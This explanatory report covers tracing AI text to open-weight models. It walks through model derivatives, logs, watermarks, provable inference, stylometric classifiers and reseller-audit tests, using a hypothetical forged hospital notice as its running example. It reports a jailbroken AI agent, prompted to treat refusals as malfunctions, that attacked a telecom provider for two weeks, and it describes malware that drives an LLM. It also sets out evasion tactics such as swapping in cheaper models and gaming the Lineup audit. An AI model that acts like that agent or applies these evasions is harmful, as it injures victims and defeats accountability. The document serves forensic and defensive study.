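# Attributing AI outputs to the models that produced them when weights are open

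## What does it mean to attribute an output to a model?

Model attribution means finding out which AI model produced a given text, image or other output. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can often find out by searching its logs. Logs help much less once a company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private, change it and share the changed version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing those copies.

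Suppose a notice appears on a town's online forum under the local hospital's name, telling patients to stop taking a common heart drug at once. The hospital didn't write it, but several patients follow it and fall ill. An investigator thinks the prose resembles the output of a popular open-weight model, and finds four altered versions of that model in use: one that someone retrained to stop refusing requests, a compressed copy of that version, a blend of it with a medical model, and an unpublished customized version that a chatbot company runs behind its website. Asking where the notice came from then means asking five questions.

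- Did AI generate the text at all? A person may have written it, or rewritten a model's draft.
- Which model family does it come from? A family is a base model, meaning the published original, together with its derivatives, the models that people have made from it.
- Which exact derivative produced it?
- On whose service did that derivative run: the chatbot company's, a rented cloud server, someone's laptop?
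- At whose request?

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If the investigator establishes the family, all four versions remain possible, as does any fifth that nobody has found. If the investigator establishes the exact derivative, its operator may still be anyone who has the file, because two people who run the same file with the same settings get texts with the same statistical properties. Conversely, an account record may identify the person who asked for the notice without revealing the model's ancestry. Different parties also need different answers. The chatbot company can close an account once it knows that the request came through its service, whatever the base model was. A site that hosts models needs to know the exact derivative before it can sensibly take one down.

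### What a derivative inherits

How far anyone can trace a derivative depends on what its maker kept from the parent. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) offers a rough measure of this by comparing two models' weights and expressing the difference as an angle. Identical models score zero, and independently trained models score close to 1.57 radians, a right angle.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a specialty or a tone, and sometimes to stop it from refusing requests. It makes small changes to the existing weights, so the derivative keeps the parent's architecture and most of its knowledge and behavior. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, a small model had moved only 0.0176 from its parent on Ritch's scale. Some fine-tuners publish just an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the parent.

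Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and speeds the model up. It is meant to preserve the model's behavior, but coarse rounding changes the weights more than a short fine-tune does. Ritch measured a distance of 0.020 for a copy at 8 bits per weight, 0.258 at 4 bits and 0.528 at 3. Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights, neurons or whole layers. The remaining parts come directly from the parent, though developers often retrain a pruned model to recover lost performance. Dropping four of a model's 28 layers gave a distance of 0.388.

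Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually without further training, so there may be more than one right answer to which family the merged model belongs to. An even blend of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, was at a distance of about 0.14 from each parent. A harsher method, which randomly discards 90% of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest, gave distances of 0.77 to 0.81.

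Distillation differs from the other cases because it can pass on a model's behavior without its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student picks up the teacher's phrasing, knowledge and some of its mistakes. Ritch's method cannot detect distillation when the student inherits no weights. It also missed a case of pruning followed by long distillation: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.565 against its larger parent, Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as two unrelated models would. Tests that look only at outputs can detect the resemblance, but not whether a model inherited the other's weights or was trained on its outputs. In the hospital case, then, prose typical of the popular open model might come from a model that shares none of its weights but was trained on its answers.

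People also stack these operations, for instance by merging two fine-tunes and quantizing the result. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

### How many candidates there are

Most of the published derivatives that can be counted are on the Hub, where the company Hugging Face hosts models for public download. Ritch reports that it held 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. A recent list of trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page, for example, included the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 alongside a quantized copy, an "uncensored" copy and an "abliterated" copy. "Abliterated" is a hobbyists' word for a model whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals.

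The largest family is Alibaba's Qwen, though counts of its derivatives vary by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that tags Qwen. The analyst firm Constellation Research cites 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer report, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000. Hugging Face's autumn report put the count above 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The autumn report also found that software identifying itself as an AI agent had created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories in September, so the uploader of a derivative may not be a person.

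Few of these models see much use. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites the summer edition in reporting that 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That helps an investigator decide where to look first, but the figure covers only downloads from one site. It leaves out private fine-tunes like the chatbot company's, and a forger might well prefer an obscure version.

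The family tree is based largely on what uploaders choose to declare. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) built a lineage network from 2,556,240 model records, taking links first from the tag in which an uploader names the base model. Many uploaders leave this tag blank. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of Hub models have no documented parentage, and describes the record of who fine-tuned whom as "almost entirely on the honor system". Declared parents can also be wrong. Ritch found several models on the Hub whose stated parents look doubtful.

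### Four kinds of evidence

An investigator may have records, the output alone, query access to a suspect model, or that model's weights. Records include a service's logs, account and payment details, download histories and the documentation that accompanies a model. Only records routinely identify the person who made the request, and they may not exist when weights are open. As Casper and colleagues point out, the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but nobody can do this for all the users of an open one. The chatbot company may have a log of the hospital notice, while someone running an open model on a laptop may have kept no record of it.

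Most investigations start with only the output, in this case the few hundred words of the notice, perhaps edited by someone. Query access, which researchers call black-box access, lets the investigator send prompts to a suspect model and study the replies. Some services also return log-probabilities, which express the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment. White-box access means having the weights, from a public download or a seized computer, and being able to run the model and observe its internal activity.

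| Question | Records | Output alone | Query access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate the text? | Yes, if a log contains it | Sometimes | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only |
| Which family? | Yes, if the log or documentation is accurate | Sometimes | Often, for the suspect model | Often, for the suspect model |
| Which exact derivative? | Yes, if the log gives the version | Rarely | Sometimes, for the suspect model | Yes, if the file matches a known one |
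| Whose service? | Yes | Only if the service adds its own mark | Can show that a service runs a suspected model | No |
| Whose request? | Yes, if the account leads to a person | No, unless the mark differs by user | No | No |

Queries and weights provide evidence about a model, but the investigator needs to trace a text. Proving that the chatbot company's product descends from the popular open model would not prove that the product wrote the notice. The investigator also needs evidence linking the notice to the product. One option is to measure how probable the notice's wording is under the suspect model, but it might be nearly as probable under a close relative of that model. Likewise, a copy of the "uncensored" version on someone's laptop shows that they had it, but the investigator would need a saved conversation or some other record to show that they used it.

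### Marks, lists and errors

Three kinds of signal can connect an output or a model to its source: watermarks, model fingerprints and content fingerprints. A watermark is a statistical signal deliberately placed in outputs, for example by biasing word choice in a pattern that only someone with a key can detect. Many text watermarks are applied by the software that picks each word, and anyone running an open-weight model can turn the watermarking off. A model fingerprint is a property of a model's weights or behavior that helps identify it. It may arise naturally in training, or the owner may plant it by teaching the model a secret response to a secret prompt. A content fingerprint is a compact descriptor of a single output. A service computes and stores one for each text or image it produces, then later checks whether a disputed item matches. The output needs no hidden signal, but the method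 works only if someone has kept this record.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Casper and colleagues, for example, call both planted behaviors and signals in the weights "model watermarks", while other researchers call them fingerprints.

Closed-set attribution assumes that the true source is on a list of candidates and picks from that list. Given the three published versions in the hospital case, a closed-set method will always choose one of them, even if the notice came from the chatbot company's unpublished model. Open-set attribution also allows the answer "none of these". It is harder, but open weights nearly always require it, because no list can include the models that people have never shared.

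A test's true positive rate is the share of real matches it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-matches it wrongly flags. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, Ritch reports a true positive rate of 96.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, with two related pairs missed. A benchmark this small cannot reliably measure lower false positive rates, because a single false match among 90 pairs already exceeds 1%. If a test with a 1% false positive rate checked each of 170,000 Qwen derivatives on the Hub as the possible author of the notice, it would wrongly flag about 1,700 of them. Numbers like these support the view in *modelDNA* that a false accusation is a worse failure for a lineage tool than a missed detection.

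### What developers report

Attribution would be easier if developers built identifying marks into their models before release and told people how to check for them. Casper and colleagues looked for signs of this in the technical reports and model cards of prominent open-weight models. Among organizations that had released foundation models in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hub downloads and chose the most downloaded model or model family from each, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma3 and gpt-oss. They added six image and video generators, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, that earlier research had linked to deepfakes.

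None of the documentation for the sixteen models mentioned techniques for model provenance, the category that covers watermarks, tests of ancestry and proofs of how a developer trained a model. But the documentation for six of the ten language models had at least a sentence on filtering training data for safety, and OpenAI had written a whole paper on what happens when someone fine-tunes gpt-oss for harmful purposes.

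Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented". Developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only models available by October 2025, which excludes most of those now at the top of the Hub's charts. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about a planted fingerprint, because anyone who learns the secret prompt can try to train the response away. An investigator who wants to know whether the model behind the hospital notice has a fingerprint may therefore have to ask the company that made it.

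## What records show which model was used?

A record can identify the model directly, so an investigator who finds one may not need to study the output's wording. In two documented cyberattacks that used open-weight models, researchers learned the model's name from files the attackers had made, a malicious program in one case and a folder of transcripts in the other. Companies that host models can also keep logs, sign the files they generate or, with much more computation, prove mathematically which model they ran. But these records exist only if someone creates and keeps them.

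### A model name inside malware

On July 10, 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, discovered a phishing campaign against government officials. The emails carried a ZIP file that was disguised as a ministry document and contained malware called LAMEHUG. The malware sent built-in task descriptions, written in ordinary language, to a language model and ran the commands it got back, whereas most malware comes with its commands already written. According to CERT-UA's alert, which The Hacker News (2025) and Security Affairs' *LameHug* both quote, LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API, the interface through which programs send requests to hosted models.

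Analysts can often tell which model malware of this kind uses. A program that calls a hosted model normally has to send the model's name with each request, along with an access token, a secret string that links the request to an account. Both are in the program's code unless it fetches them from somewhere else. LAMEHUG is a Python program packaged with PyInstaller, a common tool whose packages analysts can usually unpack.

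The Hugging Face tokens are a separate lead because each one belongs to an account. Cato CTRL, the research team of the security company Cato Networks, put their number at about 270 in an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face could look up the account behind each token and, if it kept the logs, when and from where someone used it. This might not identify the attackers, who could have stolen the tokens or opened accounts under false names. CERT-UA attributed the campaign to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, with only moderate confidence. The model's name adds little support for that attribution, since anyone with a Hugging Face account could have called the same model.

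The code shows which model the program requested, but an investigator has to trust that the service supplied that model. The code also shows this only for the copy being examined. The Hacker News lists three variants of the LAMEHUG malware, and Security Affairs mentions two. An investigator would need to check each variant, because attackers can change the model by editing one line.

### Transcripts on an attacker's server

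Saved conversations with a model are better evidence of which model was used than a name in a program's code. In 2026 the security firm Malbear Labs found more than 70 of them in an attacker's working directory during a routine sweep for directories left open to the internet (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). The transcripts and reports in the directory came from an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. The agent had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud services. It ran on DeepSeek Flash, with a prompt of about 78,000 characters that instructed the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction.

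Transcripts like these connect a model to specific actions. An investigator can look for traces of a transcript's commands in the victim's own logs. If the two agree, the case no longer depends on trusting the attacker's files. Besides identifying the model, the transcripts gave some idea of who was using it, though they did not name anyone. The operator wrote in Chinese, mostly in brief messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", but also chose a target network and put three machines off-limits. Malbear considered this consistent with an operator of Chinese origin and did not link the campaign to a state.

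The records are weaker evidence of what the attack achieved. The agent reported reaching subscriber billing records and a database that Malbear described as holding millions of patient records. Malbear's post does not say whether the firm checked these claims with any victim. An agent can be wrong about whether it succeeded, and its claims about which model it is deserve the same caution, because a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name when asked.

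Mascellino's account does not specify which file contained the name "DeepSeek Flash", and the reliability of the identification depends on that. A configuration file would show which model the operator had selected. A saved server reply might include the name the server reported. A remark by the agent about itself would be the weakest evidence of the three. The name is also fairly imprecise, since it could refer to the dated release on the Hub or any of its altered copies.

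Because the weights are open, the model's name also doesn't identify the service that ran it. The operator could have used DeepSeek's own API, another company's API, or a private server. A company might have request logs and the account's payment details. If the operator used a private server, the exposed directory could be the only record anyone ever finds, and Malbear found it because the attacker was careless.

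A shared model also doesn't show that two attacks have the same author. Over three months earlier, Poireault (2026) had reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek models against organizations in Asia. The two cases share a language and a model family, but many people unconnected to either case also speak that language and use those models.

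### Host logs and API responses

If the hospital notice came from the chatbot company's service, the company may be able to confirm this by searching its logs. A detailed log entry contains the account, the time, the IP address, the model version, the prompt and the reply. If the company saved the full text, an investigator can search for distinctive phrases from the notice, which can still work if someone edited it before posting. Many services keep less, for privacy or cost reasons. An entry with only the time and length of a reply can support a suspicion about one customer, but many other replies will have been about as long. Company policy and the law determine how long the logs are kept.

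The customer may have a record too. A typical API response includes the reply, the model's name, and an identifier for the request. A customer who saves the whole response can later give the identifier to the host, which can then find the matching log entry without searching every conversation.

The name field is easier to misread because the host's software fills it in, usually from a setting that an engineer chose, rather than by measuring what ran. The chatbot company could enter its own brand name there, and nobody outside would learn that the product was a customized open model. A dishonest host can enter any name. Sometimes the base model's name appears in a response or an error message because someone forgot to replace it. That is a good reason to investigate which model the product was built from, but the name could also be left over from an earlier version that used a different model.

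### Signed metadata

Content Credentials, which follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are meant to keep a record with the file it describes. When a tool creates an image, it writes a short statement, for example that an AI system generated the image. It adds a hash, a short string computed from the image that stops matching if anyone alters the image, and signs the statement and hash together with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature against the signer's public certificate. If the signature is valid, the holder of the private key made this statement about this file, and nobody has changed either since. Whether the statement is true depends on the signer's honesty and care.

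The AI company Anthropic adds these credentials to PNG, JPEG and other supported files that its Claude models generate, and offers a free tool for checking them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a credential signals that Claude processed the file. This doesn't establish that Claude wrote the content, since people also use Claude to proofread, translate and convert material from elsewhere. If the forger had drafted the hospital notice with an open model and then asked Claude to turn it into a poster, the poster could carry a valid Claude credential with no sign of the model that wrote the words.

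Credentials are also easy to lose. Anthropic acknowledges that re-saving a file, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. The hospital notice is text in a forum post, so if its author copied the words out of a file, any metadata stayed behind. For text, Anthropic uses a watermark in the words themselves. A user may also never receive a credential, since Anthropic adds one only where a platform offers Claude's file-generation features.

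Someone who runs an open image model at home can make images that never had a signed credential, because the signing happens in software that the user can replace, as with many text watermarks. The developer can't solve this by including its private key in the download, because anyone could then extract the key and sign any file in the developer's name. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence about where a file came from.

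### Proving which model answered

Logs, response fields and credentials all require trusting the host. A host could charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one, or an intruder could tamper with replies on their way to the user. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes these risks and warns that judging by the output alone is unreliable, even when the output is good. It proposes provable inference, in which the host supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The research group FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in this idea. Such proofs would let an auditor check that the model in service is the one outsiders evaluated, and not a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

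Anthropic built its open-source prototype, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier and reveals nothing about the secret data behind it, in this case the weights.

The host first publishes a commitment, a small piece of data tied to one exact set of weights. The host can't later substitute different weights and still produce proofs that match it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, calls the commitment a fingerprint, but it is supposed to stop matching after any change to the weights, whereas the fingerprints researchers use to trace a model's ancestry should survive some fine-tuning or compression.

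The host then answers requests as usual and builds the proofs afterward. In outline, its software repeats the model's calculation for the finished text and encodes the intermediate values so that a false step would create inconsistencies in many places, which lets the verifier check only a small sample of the encoded values. Hash functions fix these values before anyone knows which ones the verifier will check, so the host can't prepare just those. A user's computer can therefore verify the reply without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

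Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or word fragment). The proving work grows with the number of active parameters. The figures below come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

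| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, working on 24 requests at a time |
| Download for the user | 6.5 MB once per commitment, plus 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Verifying | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra work for the host | About 72 times the processor time of ordinary use, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

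This is a large improvement on earlier systems. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Even so, few commercial services could afford 72 times the computing for every reply. A host might do better to save its conversations and prove only the ones that someone disputes. FlashProve's after-the-fact design seems to allow this, but attribution would then depend on the logs again. When the work came out, Sina's *Anthropic正开发FlashProve开源系统* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to deploy it on its own service or at other labs.

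FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for the hospital notice with a short prompt but far too few for the telecom attacker's 78,000-character prompt.

The proofs seem the most dependable part. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. The fast verifier that people would use agreed with a slower Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise an exact match between its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code, so someone still has to compare them by hand. No one has formally checked the software that generates the proofs, either. A bug there shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false attribution, but it could leak information about the weights.

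Hosts that run open models can use a method that requires less computation. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the host record compact hashes of the model's internal activity as it generates text. Another party with the same weights can repeat the calculation and see whether the hashes agree, allowing for small differences between machines. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. According to the plain-language summary of *TOPLOC*, checking takes a fraction of the original computation. However, the checker needs the weights, so an outsider could not use the method to examine the chatbot company's unpublished version unless the company handed over a copy.

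### Why a proof needs a willing host

FlashProve can't identify the source of the hospital notice from the notice alone. The chatbot company would have had to commit to its model, keep or prove the conversation, and give the proof to somebody. A forger has no reason to do this, and hardly anyone produces such proofs now, so a missing one isn't evidence of where the notice came from.

Open weights add two complications. First, anyone who downloads Llama 4 Maverick and FlashProve can generate valid proofs for that model. A proof would show that Maverick produced the text, but showing whose computer it ran on would require the host's signature or some other record. Second, the proof keeps the weights secret, so it doesn't reveal their history. If the chatbot company published a commitment to its customized model, outsiders could confirm that the same model answered each time, but they would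 need the company or separate ancestry tests to tell them that it descended from a popular open model.

A valid proof that a model produced a text can also mislead about authorship. Someone could give the model a text written by a person and ask it to repeat the text word for word. The proof would be correct even though a person wrote the text, so anyone relying on the proof would want to see the prompt too.

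### What remains on private hardware

Suppose the forger downloaded the "uncensored" version of the open model and ran it on a laptop. No host could then keep a log, sign the file or prove which model was used, but ordinary digital traces may remain in several places.

| Record | What it can show | Why it may not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Download log at a model-hosting site | That an account or internet address fetched a certain file | The forger used another site or got the file from a friend |
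| Model files on the laptop | The exact derivative, if their hashes match a published copy | The forger deleted them |
| Saved chats and program logs | The prompt, the notice and the time | The program doesn't save them, or the forger turned saving off |
| Cloud rental records | Who paid for a server and when it ran | The forger owned the computer |
| The forum's log | The account and internet address that posted the notice | The forum deletes old logs |

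The forum's log may well be the quickest way to find a person, but it works just as well when no AI was involved, so it can't identify the model.

If the forger made a new derivative, its hash won't match any public model's, but the files around it may still show which models it was made from. An adapter usually comes with a small configuration file that names its base model. Some merging tools write a recipe that lists every model in the blend and its proportion. Fine-tuning software often leaves training logs and intermediate copies of the weights, and the training examples might include imitations of hospital notices. Anyone can edit or delete these files, so an investigator would want to test the weights before relying on them.

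But the investigator has to find the laptop before examining any of these files, and nothing in the notice shows where it is. If the forum has no useful log and nobody comes forward, the only evidence left is the notice itself, the few hundred words that the patients read.

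## Can text alone reveal which model wrote it?

Models differ in the words and phrases they tend to use, and software can learn these differences well enough to guess which model produced a text. To try this on the hospital notice, an investigator would choose some candidate models, give them all the same prompts and save thousands of replies from each. A program would then convert each reply into numbers, either by counting words and phrases or by using an embedding model, a neural network that represents a text's meaning and style as a list of numbers. The investigator would train a classifier to predict the source model from these numbers, check it on replies held back from training, and run it on the notice to get a score for each candidate.

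Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a reply: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier named the right model for 97.1% of the test replies, against 20% for random guessing.

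Much of the signal is in the choice of words. After the team removed punctuation and shuffled the words in every reply, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. A simpler classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 85.5%. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps, since a classifier given only elements such as headings, lists and bold text, with a placeholder for everything else, reached 73.1%. A notice posted as plain text would lack this formatting signal.

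### From five models to thousands

The 97% accuracy was for choosing among five models from five companies, each with its own training data and methods. The investigator's candidates are mostly related models, and accuracy falls sharply among those, as Sun and colleagues found with four sizes of Qwen2.5. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and more closely related ones, using a simpler classifier and about 800 prompts.

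| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from different companies | 97.1% | 20% | Sun and colleagues |
| Eight models from different families | 81.4% | 12.5% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and its July 31 update | 66.7% | 50% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters | 61.4% | 50% | Modarres and colleagues |

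Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on math problems and applied the resulting adapter at seven strengths. The classifiers could tell these versions from the original about 60% of the time, but could tell one strength from the next only 51% to 53% of the time. Other studies also found closely related models hard to tell apart. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier identified the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time, but the individual model only 49.6%. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which uses a statistical test instead of a trained classifier, reports that errors were concentrated among models of the same family.

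Text from two different models probably always differs in some way. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could tell apart models trained on identical data that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the data, though less easily as training went on. But a classifier needs samples from every candidate to learn such small differences. Collecting 10,000 replies from each of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives on the Hub would mean generating 1.7 billion texts.

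### Models that are not on the list

When Sun and colleagues trained a closed-set classifier without any Grok replies and then tested it on some, it labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT.

New versions of a known family cause a milder form of this problem. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on three other versions of each. The texts were 90 to 220 words long. Sun and colleagues' method identified the right family for 99.6% of texts from the versions in its training data, but only 72.0% of texts from the other versions. Accuracy fell to 65.3% when the texts also covered new subject areas.

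Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, did better, with 84.3% and 74.3%. It adapts a separate copy of a language model to each family's writing, then measures how well each copy predicts each token of the disputed text. It limits each token's influence so that a few unusual words can't decide the result.

ATLAS can also reject a text as coming from none of the listed models, which it does when no adapted copy predicts the text better than the original language model does. Ko and colleagues tested this with only GPT, Claude and Gemini on the list. ATLAS rejected 68% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, two unrelated open models, but at most 0.4% from seven recent DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi models. It assigned 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Ko and colleagues were measuring resemblance, but an investigator who treated these results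 as evidence of authorship would have attributed nearly all of the seven models' texts to the wrong company.

Distillation can make different models write alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time. In these tests, the writing style came more from the fine-tuning data than from the base model. *ReasonOps* (2026) found a similar effect in models' written-out reasoning, where a classifier often confused two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 even though one was built on Llama and the other on Qwen.

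Private fine-tuning can also make it harder to tell whether AI wrote a text at all. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 11.3 million tokens of scientific abstracts, and one detector's accuracy fell by 41%. But they also found that the probabilities a fine-tuned model assigns to each token of a text stay close to its base model's. Their detector runs a text through several base models and uses the probabilities they assign to its tokens. On text from fine-tuned models that were not in its training data, its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was above 96%. That score measures how well the detector separates AI text from human text, so it doesn't show how well it identifies the model family.

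### Short, rewritten and constrained texts

Someone may have edited the notice or run it through a second model. When Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every reply, their accuracy at identifying the source from eight candidates fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. Also removing the formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the first and last few words lowered it to 55.9%. With only 50 words of that altered text, accuracy was 22% to 27%, roughly twice the chance rate.

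Sun and colleagues reported a smaller loss from paraphrasing. Their classifiers were 91.4% accurate on paraphrased replies and 58.1% accurate on one-paragraph summaries written by a model, but they had been trained on text rewritten the same way. An investigator would have to guess how someone had altered the notice and prepare training samples to match.

The kind of task can affect accuracy even more than paraphrasing does. Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right 95.3% of the time when prompts asked for an argument or advice, but only 35.9% of the time when they asked a model to rewrite a given passage. A rewriting task fixes most of the content, which leaves the model fewer choices. If the forger pasted in a genuine hospital notice and asked for a few changes, the result may contain little of the model's own style.

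### When a model continues another's conversation

Earlier text in a conversation can also change a model's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers of access to expensive models. A dishonest reseller could answer the first four turns with the model the customer paid for, then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because each request includes the whole conversation so far. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the switch saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

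When a cheaper model replaces another partway through a conversation, it tends to imitate the earlier replies, which makes it harder to detect. Tian set a classifier to flag text that did not look like the claimed model's, with a target false positive rate of 5%. When the claimed model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 0.97 in DeepSeek's own conversations but 0.72 in conversations it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 0.87 to 0.54. The drop was much smaller for some pairs. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.92.

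To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style while keeping their content. The substitute then wrote more like that third model, so it was copying style and not just facts or phrases. The effect was still present six turns later. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek to 0.83 but did not improve detection of MiniMax M3, a substitute that was not in the training data. A forger might similarly make a notice harder to attribute by drafting it with one model and revising it with another, though Tian tested continued conversations, not pasted drafts.

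### The Lineup test

Tian's remedy, called Lineup, compares the reseller's reply with replies that the genuine model gives to the same conversation. It works as follows:

1. The auditor has an ordinary conversation through the reseller.
2. At each turn under test, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times, using the same settings. Tian used four of these reference replies.
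3. A classifier scores how typical each reply is of the claimed model.
4. The auditor ranks the reseller's reply among the references and converts the rank into a number *u* between 0 and 1, where a low value means the reply looks out of place.
5. The auditor combines the values of *u* from several turns into one result.

The formula is *u* = (*L* + *V*(*T* + 1)) / (*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of references, *L* is the number that score lower than the reseller's reply, *T* is the number that tie with it, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, all five replies come from the same model under the same conditions, so the reseller's reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This makes every value of *u* equally likely, however good the classifier is.

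One turn is weak evidence, because an honest reply comes last among five 20% of the time. Lineup therefore sums −2 ln *u* over the turns and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. At a 5% false positive rate, a single turn with *u* at 0.1 gives 4.6, below the one-turn cutoff of 6.0, while four such turns give 18.4, above the four-turn cutoff of 15.5.

In tests with Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions. After four turns, it had caught 81% of 240 sessions that used a substitute model. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The timing of the references matters because providers change their systems. In an earlier run, with references collected two to four days late, Lineup rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. A reseller who knows the scoring method can generate eight replies and send the most convincing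 one, which cut detection from 0.90 to 0.78 in tests on open models.

Lineup checks a claim about a known conversation, but the investigator has neither a claim nor a conversation for the hospital notice.

### Traces of the training order

The methods above depend on style, which other models can share. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for traces of one particular training run. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and reused, with the old writing still faintly visible. Somewhat similarly, later training partly overwrites what a language model learned earlier, so the model retains examples from late in training better. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so a model unrelated to a training run should not favor the examples that came late in it.

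The test is simplest when the developer can query the suspect model. The developer takes a sample of training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the correlation between probability and position in the training order. It then randomly reshuffles the positions many times, recalculating the correlation each time. The p-value is roughly the share of reshuffled orders that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. If the suspect model is independent, the real order is equivalent to another random order, so a p-value below 0.01 occurs only 1% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a standard formula for the correlation instead of running billions of reshuffles.

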